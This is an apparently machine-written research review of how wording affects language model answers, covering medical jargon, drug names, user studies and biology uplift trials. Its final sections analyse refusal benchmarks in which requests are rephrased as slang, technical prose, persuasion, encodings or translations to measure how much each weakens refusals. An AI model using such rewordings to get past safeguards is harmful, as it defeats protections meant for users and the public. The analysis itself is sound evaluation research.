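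Of the resulting 39 comparisons, 20 showed no change, 18 showed a drop of 0.01 and one showed a rise of 0.02. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, went from 0.76 to 0.75 in the group that includes English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0.80. The drops are consistent enough to suggest a real effect, but it averages less than half a percentage point. The answer options may have helped to keep it small, because the model can also use them to work out what a loosely worded question is about.

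*Evaluating LLM Multiple Choice Question Answering Ability*, a student paper by Bashir at Brown University, compared five levels of wording. Bashir sampled 10,000 questions from each of two science and medical datasets and had five models rewrite them for professionals, college students, high school students, elementary school pupils and toddlers. Each model then answered its own rewritten questions. Accuracy fell slightly as jargon decreased, except that it rose from the professional to the college level and dropped sharply at the toddler level.

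Bashir suggests that jargon may steer a model towards more reliable training text, such as a doctor's notes rather than an anti-vaccine blog, but errors in rewriting are at least as good an explanation. One model confused the compounds spermine and spermidine, although this happened at the college level, where accuracy was high. Some questions also test whether the model knows a piece of jargon, and they no longer do so once the jargon is removed. Each model answered questions it had rewritten itself, so a model that rewrote them badly would make its own test harder.

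Aguiar and colleagues first tried to produce their patients' descriptions with GPT-4o and Llama 3. Both models sometimes left out important facts, such as the patient's sex, so one of the researchers rewrote all 50 descriptions by hand. This makes the wording more reliable, but it also makes the result depend on one person's idea of how patients write. None of these tests involved real patients looking for help.

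### Brand names and generic names

Medicines allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can change one name and leave the rest of the question unchanged. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names* (2024) explains that a drug has three kinds of name. The chemical name 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid, the generic name ibuprofen and the brand name Advil all refer to the same painkiller. Doctors and textbooks tend to use the generic name, while many patients know the brand.

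In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in existing medical tests, using physicians' annotations as a guide. They used the resulting dataset, RABBITS, to compare how well open and commercial models did with each kind of name, and found the models "surprisingly fragile" to the swaps. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), a later paper on Chinese medicines by Li, Cai and colleagues, describes the problem as a mismatch between the brand names that patients use and the names that dominate medical literature, which fits the frequency explanation.

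The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have probably seen the brand and generic names of common drugs together many times. Still, the experiment showed that a model's score on a medical exam could depend on whether the questions used a drug's brand name or its generic name. This may also help explain the results on clinical trials, because Aguiar and colleagues replaced "allopurinol" with the brand name "Zyloric" in one patient's description.

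Even swapping brand and generic drug names changes more than familiarity, because a generic name usually contains a clue to what the drug does, which the brand name may lack.

### Clues inside technical names

The World Health Organization approves generic drug names, and its rules require each one to include a stem that indicates the drug's action or ingredients. The "-profen" in "ibuprofen" and "ketoprofen", for example, marks both as non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. Someone who knows the system can make a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar "-profen" drug, but couldn't do the same from a brand name like "Advil".

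Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use these clues in *What's in a Name?*. They started with 655 name parts from an American Medical Association list, most of which they could pair with a real drug, such as "ampicillin". For each name part, they invented a drug name by attaching the real ending to a meaningless beginning, as in "dimicillin", and another word from two meaningless parts, as in "dimiglimto".

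In a multiple-choice test, ten models had to choose the meaning of each drug name. The options were the definition that matched the name's ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and a statement that the drug did not exist. A second test put the names into questions a user might ask, such as whether the drug was effective for a particular condition.

Models treated invented drug names as real much more often when the names had real drug endings than when they were wholly made up. They described "dimicillin" as an antibiotic, and some even accepted "tablecillin". In the multiple-choice test, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models followed the endings more than small models did. Two small models with extra medical training often treated even the meaningless names as real medicines when answering users' questions. Asking models to reason step by step made them more cautious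 about invented drugs, but they also recognized slightly fewer real ones.

The researchers tried ten different beginnings with each ending on two small models, and few endings produced the same response every time.

The invented names show that an ending can be enough for a confident answer. To find out how much endings contribute to answers about real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared the probability *p* that a model gave to the right definition under different versions of each name. In simplified form, their score for the ending is

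(*p* for "dimicillin" − *p* for "dimiglimto") / (*p* for "ampicillin" − *p* for "dimiglimto").

Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for "dimicillin", 0.20 for "dimiglimto" and 0.90 for "ampicillin". The score is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.71, so the ending alone accounts for 71% of the difference that the real name makes. The researchers calculated similar scores for the beginning of the name and for both parts together. They averaged each score over ten invented variants, and if one average was clearly the largest, they assigned the drug to the matching category. They put drugs whose real names did not reliably raise the probability in a "no signal" category.

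The table shows results for 653 real drugs in the multiple-choice test. Accuracy is the share of answers in which the model chose the right definition for the real name. The table leaves out two small categories.

| Model | Whole name matters most | Ending matters most | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 115 drugs, 76% accuracy | 120 drugs, 74% accuracy | 384 drugs, 21% accuracy |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 157 drugs, 79% accuracy | 206 drugs, 80% accuracy | 250 drugs, 13% accuracy |
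| Meditron3 7B | 152 drugs, 89% accuracy | 204 drugs, 85% accuracy | 242 drugs, 24% accuracy |

Accuracy was about the same whether the ending of a drug's name or the whole name mattered more, so a tester who saw only the scores could not tell the two groups apart. The models rarely mentioned relying on the ending, and they sometimes gave one drug the properties of another with the same ending. A correct answer about a drug's class can therefore suggest more knowledge of that drug than the model has.

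These categories can be misleading. A model that knows ampicillin well, and also knows what "-cillin" means, could give "dimicillin" nearly as high a probability as "ampicillin". The method would then put ampicillin in the "ending" column even though the model knows the drug. The "no signal" column can also mislead when the question is whether a drug is real. In that test, Meditron3 had no signal for 474 drugs but accepted 83% of them as real, because it answered yes to almost anything.

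Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from the institute that develops Olmo, reports that the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs and appeared to depend on the name's ending for another 12% to 18%. Each range spans the results for the two kinds of question. The figures fairly describe how one small model responded, but they don't show how many of the drugs it had never learned about. Large commercial models probably know many more of these drugs individually, though the multiple-choice results suggest that they are also better at using the endings.

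In a paired test, a model can therefore score higher with technical wording even if it knows no more under the technical name. Part of the advantage of "ibuprofen" over "Advil" could come from the ending "-profen". Systematic chemical names reveal even more, since they describe the structure of the molecule. Researchers could control for this by adding invented names with real endings, which would show how much the ending alone helps. They could also ask questions that can't be answered from the ending, such as how two drugs of the same class differ.

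Plain names contain clues too. "Baking soda" indicates a use for the compound, while the technical name, "sodium hydrogencarbonate", indicates what it contains, so which name helps more will depend on the question.

Ordinary words in a name can also give false clues. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 220 traditional Chinese medicines, whose names often contain such words. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. When the researchers asked for the ingredients, the models often took them from the name and filled out the list with common herbs. One model listed licorice for 153 of the medicines, although only 55 contain it.

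In a second test, the models had to classify lists of ingredients as correct or incorrect. Half the lists were wrong, and accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers gave a general-purpose model relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia, its accuracy rose to 82%. The models were small or old, but the improvement shows how much reference text in a prompt can make up for missing knowledge, as it may have done in the study of trial abstracts.

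### The wording of answers

Models also choose between technical and plain terms when they write. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, described 19 mental health cases to 41 models in three ways: as a clinician writing about a patient, a caregiver writing about a loved one, and a person writing about themselves. They followed each description with a question about treatment and collected 35,055 answers. Many models answered clinicians as a consulting colleague might, but gave caregivers and patients simpler and more hedged advice.

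The asker's role and writing style changed together, so the models may have responded to either or both. The clinician wrote in the clipped language of a medical chart and asked about "medications", the caregiver wrote in plain English, and the patient wrote in casual, misspelled sentences and asked about "meds". Separating the two effects would require prompts in which a clinician writes casually and a patient writes in chart language.

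The simpler advice to caregivers and patients is consistent with plain questions getting plainer answers. It doesn't show that the model used different knowledge. A pharmacist might say "Advil" to a customer and "ibuprofen" to a colleague while knowing the same things about the drug.

Some models are worse at writing plain language than technical language. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 122,789 medical images from eight types of imaging, each with one caption for experts and one for laypeople. To write the lay captions, they looked up plain equivalents for the medical terms and had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the text. A second model checked the result against the image and the expert caption. They took these steps partly because earlier work they cite reported that simple rewriting by a language model introduces factual errors into up to 7% of clinical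 reports.

They then tested 33 models that can describe images. Models with medical training wrote good expert captions but did much worse in plain language. General-purpose models wrote captions that were easier to understand but lacked clinical precision. The medical models probably struggled with plain language because, as Jang and colleagues point out, they learned almost entirely from text written by and for experts.

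This tests writing, so it doesn't show that the medical models would misunderstand a question in plain language. Models that could not produce Australian slang or German animal names often seemed to understand them, and the same may be true of lay medical terms.

### The missing test of hobbyist terms

None of these experiments tests hobbyist vocabulary. Their informal wording is everyday language, patients' language or brand names, so the results may not carry over to hobbyist terms. Plain language often loses detail, as the patients' descriptions did, but a hobbyist term may keep all of it. To a photographer, "fifty prime" specifies both the focal length and the absence of zoom, just as "50 mm fixed-focal-length lens" does. The loss of detail that was the main cause of lower scores in the clinical-trial study might therefore not occur with hobbyist terms.

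A direct test could have experienced amateur photographers write each question twice, once in their own terms and once in textbook terms. They would need to check that both versions test the same fact, and the models would have to answer without reference text or a list of options. A third version in plain words would help separate the effect of informality from the effect of lost detail.

Most existing tests start with an exam question, a clinical description or a reference text and translate it into plainer language, so the answers are mostly facts that technical or official sources already contain. If the advantage of informal names lies in practical knowledge that amateurs share only among themselves, these tests would miss it. A fairer test would also translate questions from photography forums, such as how to tell whether a used "nifty fifty" focuses badly, into the language of an optics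 textbook.

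## Studies of people asking in their own words

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher or a program chose the wording. Letting people question a model in their own words makes a test more realistic, but the result is harder to interpret because people also leave out necessary facts and may misread or ignore a correct answer. If they do worse than the model does alone, vocabulary is only one possible cause, and it looks like a minor one in the studies that allow a comparison.

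### Members of the public with medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Each person had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites they trusted.

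When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

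The conversation transcripts show that the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases. On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer.

The model's understanding of informal words is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because by then the model had already named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people's choices among them were not much more accurate. Unfamiliar medical terms in the answers may have made the choice harder, but the study did not test this.

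The smaller drop came at least partly from missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Vocabulary probably mattered less, since the researchers had chosen conditions whose symptoms people could describe without specialist terms, and the models did very well on the scenarios as written. The participants' own descriptions may still have been vaguer than the scenarios. Two people sent very similar messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Small differences in wording or random variation in a model's answers could explain the different advice.

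Participants could also have lost points for using informal words. A program compared the conditions they named with a list from doctors and allowed for a 20% difference in spelling. It would accept a misspelled "haemorrhage" but might reject "bleed". However, it missed only two correct answers in a sample of 200 that the researchers scored by hand, so the effect was probably small.

The models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better when tested alone. But people may not benefit much if they still leave out symptoms or overlook the right suggestion.

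### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, put the scenario into lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants. Simulated patients can use lay words, but they seem to be a poor guide to what people leave out or how they use the answers.

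In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of noisy patient narratives using only simulated patients. They had a language model turn lists of symptoms into 3,600 sets of three descriptions, one clean, one moderately noisy and one very noisy. They trained three small models to diagnose from the clean descriptions and tested them on all three versions. Accuracy fell from 97% to 98% on clean text to 79.2% for BERT, 86.2% for ClinicalBERT and 87.1% for Flan-T5 on the noisiest text.

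Some drop was likely, since the models had trained only on clean text. The noise also included much more than lay vocabulary. In one example, the clean description of psoriasis mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The noisiest version adds itching, hives, pollen and a new cat, all of which could reasonably suggest an allergy, so a model might have understood every word and still got the diagnosis wrong.

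### Sources for expert and public questions

Questions from the public may also get answers that are less well supported by the sources they cite. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources cited by seven models supported what the models wrote. They used 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources.

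Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which four of the researchers wrote about an earlier version of the study, breaks down the results by type of question. The questions came from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. GPT-4 with web search could fully substantiate only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, compared with slightly more than half of its answers overall. (By coincidence, about 30% of its individual statements across all questions had no support, which is a different measure.)

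Yun and colleagues describe this result as a gap between questions from experts and questions from the public. That fairly summarizes the extremes, but the models did about as well on questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, which are also written for the public, as on those based on UpToDate. If plain language were the main problem, the models should have done worse on the Mayo Clinic questions too, unless the program that generated those questions made their wording more technical.

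The Reddit questions also differed in substance. Many had no clearly defined answer or needed information from several areas of medicine, so good sources may have been harder to find. An answer without a supporting source can also still be correct. The 30% figure is a good reason to worry about the references people get, but it provides little evidence about vocabulary.

### Missing words and missing facts

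Doctors take a history because they expect patients to leave things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first words and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the one eventually accepted in 66 cases. Language models are poor at asking for missing details, according to earlier findings cited in *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations.

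A test of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, gives a rough idea of the relative size of the two problems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reused 60 cases from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), who had tested the consumer product ChatGPT Health. Six frontier models judged the cases in the original structured format and in more naturally phrased free text.

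| Information in the case | Structured format | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and objective data | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Symptoms only | 76.9% | 72.6% |

Free text lowered accuracy by two to four points, while cases without objective data scored 10 to 12 points lower than cases with it. The cases with only symptoms may have been harder in other ways, and the free-text version changed the format as well as the phrasing. Even so, the combined effect of phrasing and format was well under half the difference associated with missing information.

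The most direct comparison of vocabulary and missing facts comes from programming. In *Substance Beats Style* (2024), Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw examples of what a short program should do and described the program in words. A model then wrote code from the description. If the code failed, the student could edit the description and try again.

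The researchers tested vocabulary by replacing one term at a time, such as "integers" with "whole numbers", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tried 65 replacements, all terms that students use, on two sizes of Llama 3.1. Most effects were small or absent, and replacing students' loose terms with standard ones produced no reliable gain. One of the few improvements came from using the plainer word "change" for converting data from one type to another.

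Some replacements did lower the success rate. Replacing "list" with "set" did the most harm, probably because a set is a different data type in Python, the language the students used. Replacing "return" with "print" also did harm, since the two are different operations. These words cause trouble because they have another technical meaning, much as "bear" has another everyday one.

To test for missing facts, experienced teachers listed the information each task required and checked which pieces the students had included. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every piece and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. One student described how to total a grocery bill but forgot to mention rounding to two decimal places, and adding that made the next attempt work. Students who got the same wrong result again after an edit were usually rewording a prompt that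 still lacked a fact.

The researchers controlled the vocabulary but not the facts, so the comparison is not quite even. Students who left out a fact may have written worse prompts in other respects, which would exaggerate the gap between 86% and 40%. Programming prompts also describe a task rather than ask for stored knowledge, so an unusual hobbyist term could matter more in a factual question. Still, the result shows that a simple correlation can mislead, because weak prompts often contained loose terminology but correcting it did not fix them.

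### Novices with models

Studies of dangerous capabilities use the term "uplift" for an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always find.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a preregistered randomized trial of virology-related laboratory work by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, found no significant overall benefit from access to language models. Of the 77 novices with access to models and the internet, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of the 76 with the internet alone (p = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from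 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that tests with expert-written technical questions may overstate how useful models are to novices, because novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but vocabulary is only part of it, and the trial did not vary vocabulary.

The result was very different on digital tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared how 57 novices did with and without models on eight sets of biology problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

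Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%. But the experts had no access to models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison shows how much models can help novices, but not whether an expert would get better answers from the same model by asking in technical terms.

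The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Refusals probably explain little of this gap, since about 90% of the novices with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Vocabulary is also an unlikely explanation, because every participant received the question as a document and could copy its technical wording into the prompt. More likely, novices did not always trust or use the best answer, as in the medical experiment.

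*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study of planning by people with limited scientific training. Expert graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift in only one of four domains. Here too, the experts judged the results and did not use the models, so the study did not test whether the experts' vocabulary would have helped.

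### Isolating vocabulary

User studies can show how much of a model's ability people are able to use. To measure how much their vocabulary affects this, researchers would have to keep each person's exact messages and list the facts that the person knew but left out. They could then give the model four versions of the person's first message. In the example below, a photographer is holding the camera too close to the subject for the lens to focus.

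| | Own words | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as sent | "Why are my nifty fifty shots of flowers blurry?" | "Why are my 50 mm fixed-focal-length lens shots of flowers blurry?" |
| Missing fact added | The same, plus "I'm 20 cm away." | The same, plus "I'm 20 cm away." |

Suppose the model gives the right explanation 40% of the time for the original message, 44% with technical terms, 80% with the distance added, and 82% with both changes. Using technical terms then raises the success rate by an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points, while adding the missing distance raises it by an average of (40 + 38)/2 = 39 points. Researchers would need to run each version many times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of wording.

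Removing facts is easier than adding them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) deletes the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and leaves the rest unchanged. This sometimes removes the user's request, so someone has to check the results by hand.

The records should also separate recognition, willingness and competence, and include what the person finally concluded. Otherwise a failure to recognize "nifty fifty" would look the same as a correct answer that the photographer ignored. Some of these data already exist. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations from their study, and Hong and colleagues logged their participants' chats. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, a study of 116,890 sessions on a symptom-checking website, separates people's first complaints from the details they reported later.

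Novices tend to lack both the technical terms and the knowledge of which facts are important, while experienced hobbyists know the important facts but may describe them in their own terms. A study comparing amateur photographers with optics students on the same models and problems would therefore separate the effects of vocabulary and missing information much better than any of these trials.

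## Refusal benchmarks that word the same request in different ways

Refusal benchmarks give a model requests that a developer might want it to decline, and measure how many it carries out. Some word each request in several styles, which makes them the most direct evidence on whether slang weakens refusals. Research on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) has found that both informal and scholarly styles can change whether a model refuses. The benchmarks measure how large the change is for particular models, and their results have been inconsistent. In 2024, technical terms weakened refusals more than slang did in all eight models tested. In 2026, slang had a larger effect on one leading model than any of 19 other styles, but that model was unusual.

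### How SORRY-Bench works

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merges the categories of ten earlier safety benchmarks into 44 and has ten requests for each, 440 in all. Five categories concern hate speech, and 19 concern help with crimes and other legal wrongs. Another 15 cover topics that some developers consider inappropriate, such as promoting a religion, and the last five cover specialist advice, such as legal advice, so many of the requests are fairly mild. On average, the 56 models tested carried out about three quarters of the requests for legal advice but only about a tenth of those involving harassment.

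The researchers reworded each request in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more requests. Six of the rewordings change the writing style, including versions with slang, technical terms, uncommon dialects and misspellings. Five add some form of persuasion, four encode the text, and five translate it into another language. GPT-4 wrote the slang and technical versions after seeing a few examples, so the benchmark tests slang as GPT-4 writes it. This may differ from the slang people write, since Wu and Sun found that models rely more on newly coined words than people do.

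Each model receives a fulfillment rate, the share of requests that a judge says it carried out. A request counts as fulfilled if the answer contains substantial content that directly helps with it, even if the answer opens with an apology or a warning. Any other answer, including nonsense, counts as a refusal. A model that misunderstands a slang word and writes about something else therefore gets the same score as a model that understands the request and declines it. The fulfillment rate depends on both whether the model understands the request and whether it is willing to help. It largely leaves out competence, because the judge does not check whether the content is correct.

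The judge is a small language model that Xie and colleagues trained on 2,640 human labels. On a separate set of answers, it agreed with people on 93.4% of the fulfilled requests and 91.1% of the refusals. It sometimes classified a bulleted list of harmless advice as fulfilling the request, and a harmful answer that ended with a disclaimer as a refusal.

### Slang and technical terms in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested eight models on all 20 styles. The table shows each model's fulfillment rate on the original requests and how many percentage points that rate changed with slang and with technical terms. The models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

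| Model | Original requests | Change with slang | Change with technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | +17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | +13 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | +16 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +8 |

Technical terms raised the rate for all eight models, by an average of 13.5 points. Slang raised it for four models, lowered it for three and left it unchanged for one, with an average rise of about one point. With 440 requests, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about six points. All eight effects of technical terms exceed that, but only three slang effects do: the rises for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and the drop for Mistral 7B. Other details of a test can matter just as much. Adding a general instruction to be helpful cut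 Llama 3 8B's rate from 22% to 11%, a bigger change than slang made.

If the models had learned to associate refusal mainly with technical terms, one would expect the opposite results. These results would make more sense if refusal training had mostly used plainly worded requests, although the study did not examine training data. Another possible explanation is that technical wording can make a request sound like professional or academic work, which changes its apparent purpose as well as its vocabulary. Technical wording may also draw out longer, more structured answers, which the judge was prone to mistake for fulfillment.

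The drops with slang are also ambiguous, because a small model such as Mistral 7B may have misunderstood some of the slang, or GPT-4 may have lost part of the request when rewording it. The judge compares each answer with the original request, so in either case the model would seem to have refused. GPT-4o, probably the most capable of the eight, had the largest rise with slang, which would make sense if slang can make a model more willing only when the model understands it.

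A higher fulfillment rate can reflect a deliberate policy rather than a safety failure. GPT-4o carried out 30% of the original requests, about twice as many as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's decision to let the newer model discuss more sensitive subjects.

### The audit of 17 systems

Latif, Dailey and colleagues published results for newer models in November 2026, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They mainly studied whether training small open models to reason makes them less safe, but they also tried SORRY-Bench's 20 styles on 17 systems. Nine of these are separate models, and the other eight are four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each tested with its reasoning mode on and off.

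OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out 17.0% of the original requests, 13.4% on average over the 20 styles, and 26.1% in slang, its worst style. It was the only one of the nine separate models whose worst style was slang. For the other eight, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, the worst style was one of the five that use persuasion.

The appendix tables give the highest rate for each Qwen3 system but don't name the style, so slang could have been the worst style for one to nine of the 17. The true number is probably close to one. For example, the largest Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, averaged 97.1% over the persuasion styles and 61.9% over the writing styles, and its highest rate in any style was 98.0%.

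Slang was also the worst style for VibeThinker-3B, a small model that Latif and colleagues retrained to be safer and added to the study later. It carried out 19.0% of the original requests and 23.4% of the slang versions. (The table lists the rise as 5.7 points instead of 4.4, a discrepancy the researchers flag but do not resolve.) Before the retraining, it did worst on a persuasion style, carrying out 58.8% of those requests.

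Persuasion hardly works on GPT-5.5 or the retrained model. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.0% over the persuasion styles, the same as on the original requests. Slang may therefore have ranked first partly because the other styles had so little effect. Slang could weaken the refusals of the two Claude models just as much, but a table of worst styles would not show it because persuasion affected those models more. The count of one in nine is therefore a poor guide to how often slang weakens refusals.

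### Why GPT-5.5's average fell

Breaking down GPT-5.5's results by type of style shows that rewording does not usually make the model more cautious, even though its average over the styles (13.4%) is lower than its rate on the original requests (17.0%). The published average for all six writing styles is 19.3%. Without the one at 26.1%, the other five average (6 × 19.3 − 26.1)/5 = 17.9%.

| Wording | Number of styles | GPT-5.5's average fulfillment rate |
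|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 17.0% |
| Slang | 1 | 26.1% |
| Other writing styles | 5 | 17.9% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 17.0% |
| Translation | 5 | 9.8% |
| Code | 4 | 4.7% |

The coded requests lower the average most. The model is supposed to answer in the same code, and a program decodes every answer before the judge reads it. If the model replies in ordinary English, the decoding turns the reply into gibberish, which the judge counts as a refusal. A low rate may therefore mean only that the model could not handle the code. Translated requests have a similar problem, because a small translation program converts the first 3,000 characters of each answer into English and ignores the rest. Without the coded and translated requests, GPT-5.5's average is 18.3%, slightly above its rate on the original wording.

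The relative effects of slang and technical terms have also changed since 2024. Slang was the worst of all 20 for GPT-5.5, so technical terms, one of the other five writing styles, cannot have raised its rate by more than slang did. In all eight older models, technical terms had the larger effect, by only one point in Llama 3 70B but by seven in GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

### How much of the slang effect is real

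The highest of 20 measurements tends to be too high, because it is partly the luckiest. Suppose that no style had any effect and GPT-5.5's true rate was always 17.0%. With 440 requests, each measured rate would have a standard error of

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 440) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

If all 20 styles had the same true rate, the highest of 20 independent measurements would be about 1.87 standard errors above it on average. The worst style would then score about 17.0 + 1.87 × 1.8 = 20.4%. The measured rate of 26.1% is well above that, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But chance could account for roughly three points of the nine-point gap, and a repeat of the test would probably find a smaller one.

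The same test can give quite different results when repeated. In another part of their study, Latif and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with a retrained version on 200 requests, then repeated the comparison with the same recorded settings. The retrained version's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. They therefore collected eight answers to each request for their main experiment, but the test of 20 styles has only one answer per request.

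Missing answers are a further complication. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 54 of the 440 original requests, possibly because it used up its 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37. If the judge counted all 91 as refusals, the model carried out about 75 of the remaining 349 requests, or 21.4%. If none of the slang requests led to an empty or blocked reply, and the model otherwise behaved the same way, its rate would rise from 17.0% to 21.4%. That would account for about half of the gap without any change in the model's willingness. The researchers counted missing answers only for the original wording, so it's unclear whether this happened.

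The choice of judge affects the figures even more than the missing answers do. Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same model's answers to the original requests as safe or unsafe, and it marked only 3.4% as unsafe, compared with the 17.0% that SORRY-Bench's judge counted as fulfilled. Much of the difference is probably because one judge assessed safety and the other assessed fulfillment. A good answer to a legal question fulfills the request, but few people would call it unsafe. The choice of judge can also change how the models rank. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, had a lower fulfillment rate than GPT-5.5 and both Claude models but a higher unsafe rate than any of them.

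Mistakes by SORRY-Bench's judge may explain some of the rest. If it makes the same proportion of errors on GPT-5.5 as it did on the models of 2024, then a true fulfillment rate *f* leads to a measured rate of

0.934*f* + 0.089(1 − *f*).

A measured rate of 17.0% then corresponds to a true rate of 9.6%, and 26.1% corresponds to 20.4%. The correction lowers both rates but slightly widens the gap between them, so the judge's errors could explain the slang effect only if they were more common on slang requests. That could happen if GPT-5.5 declined those requests in a chattier way and the judge missed more of those refusals.

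Slang probably made GPT-5.5 somewhat more willing to answer, though by less than nine points. The tables do not break the increase down by category, so it could have come mostly from mild requests, such as those for legal advice. The increase also does not show that the model knows more in slang, because under the same rule a confident but wrong explanation of why a "nifty fifty" focuses badly would count as fulfilled.

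### Changes hidden by an average

A style can also change which requests a model refuses without changing its overall refusal rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, using 370 harmful requests and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent each request in its original wording, as a paraphrase, as an indirect version and in two versions that used some Chinese. None of the rewordings is slang or technical prose, but the design addresses several of the problems in the 17-system audit.

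To measure random variation, the researchers sent the original requests to two of the models five times each, on the least random setting. The wording of the answers often varied, but the judge's verdict never changed from safe to unsafe. Differences between wordings are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for those two models. The researchers also had the judge check that each rewording kept the meaning of the original. Excluding the rewordings that failed this check made little difference to the results.

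No single wording produced the most unsafe answers for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe answers less common. Yet depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests received a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. The share of requests that received an unsafe answer in at least one of the five wordings was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share in the worst single wording.

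GPT-5.5's rate in its worst style is therefore probably lower than the share of the 440 requests it would carry out in at least one style. The rate also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A rise of nine points could mean that slang turned 9% of the requests from refused to fulfilled and none the other way, or that it turned 15% one way and 6% the other. In the second case, slang would make refusals less predictable as well as less frequent. A paired test, which compares the answers to each request with and without slang, could distinguish the two cases.

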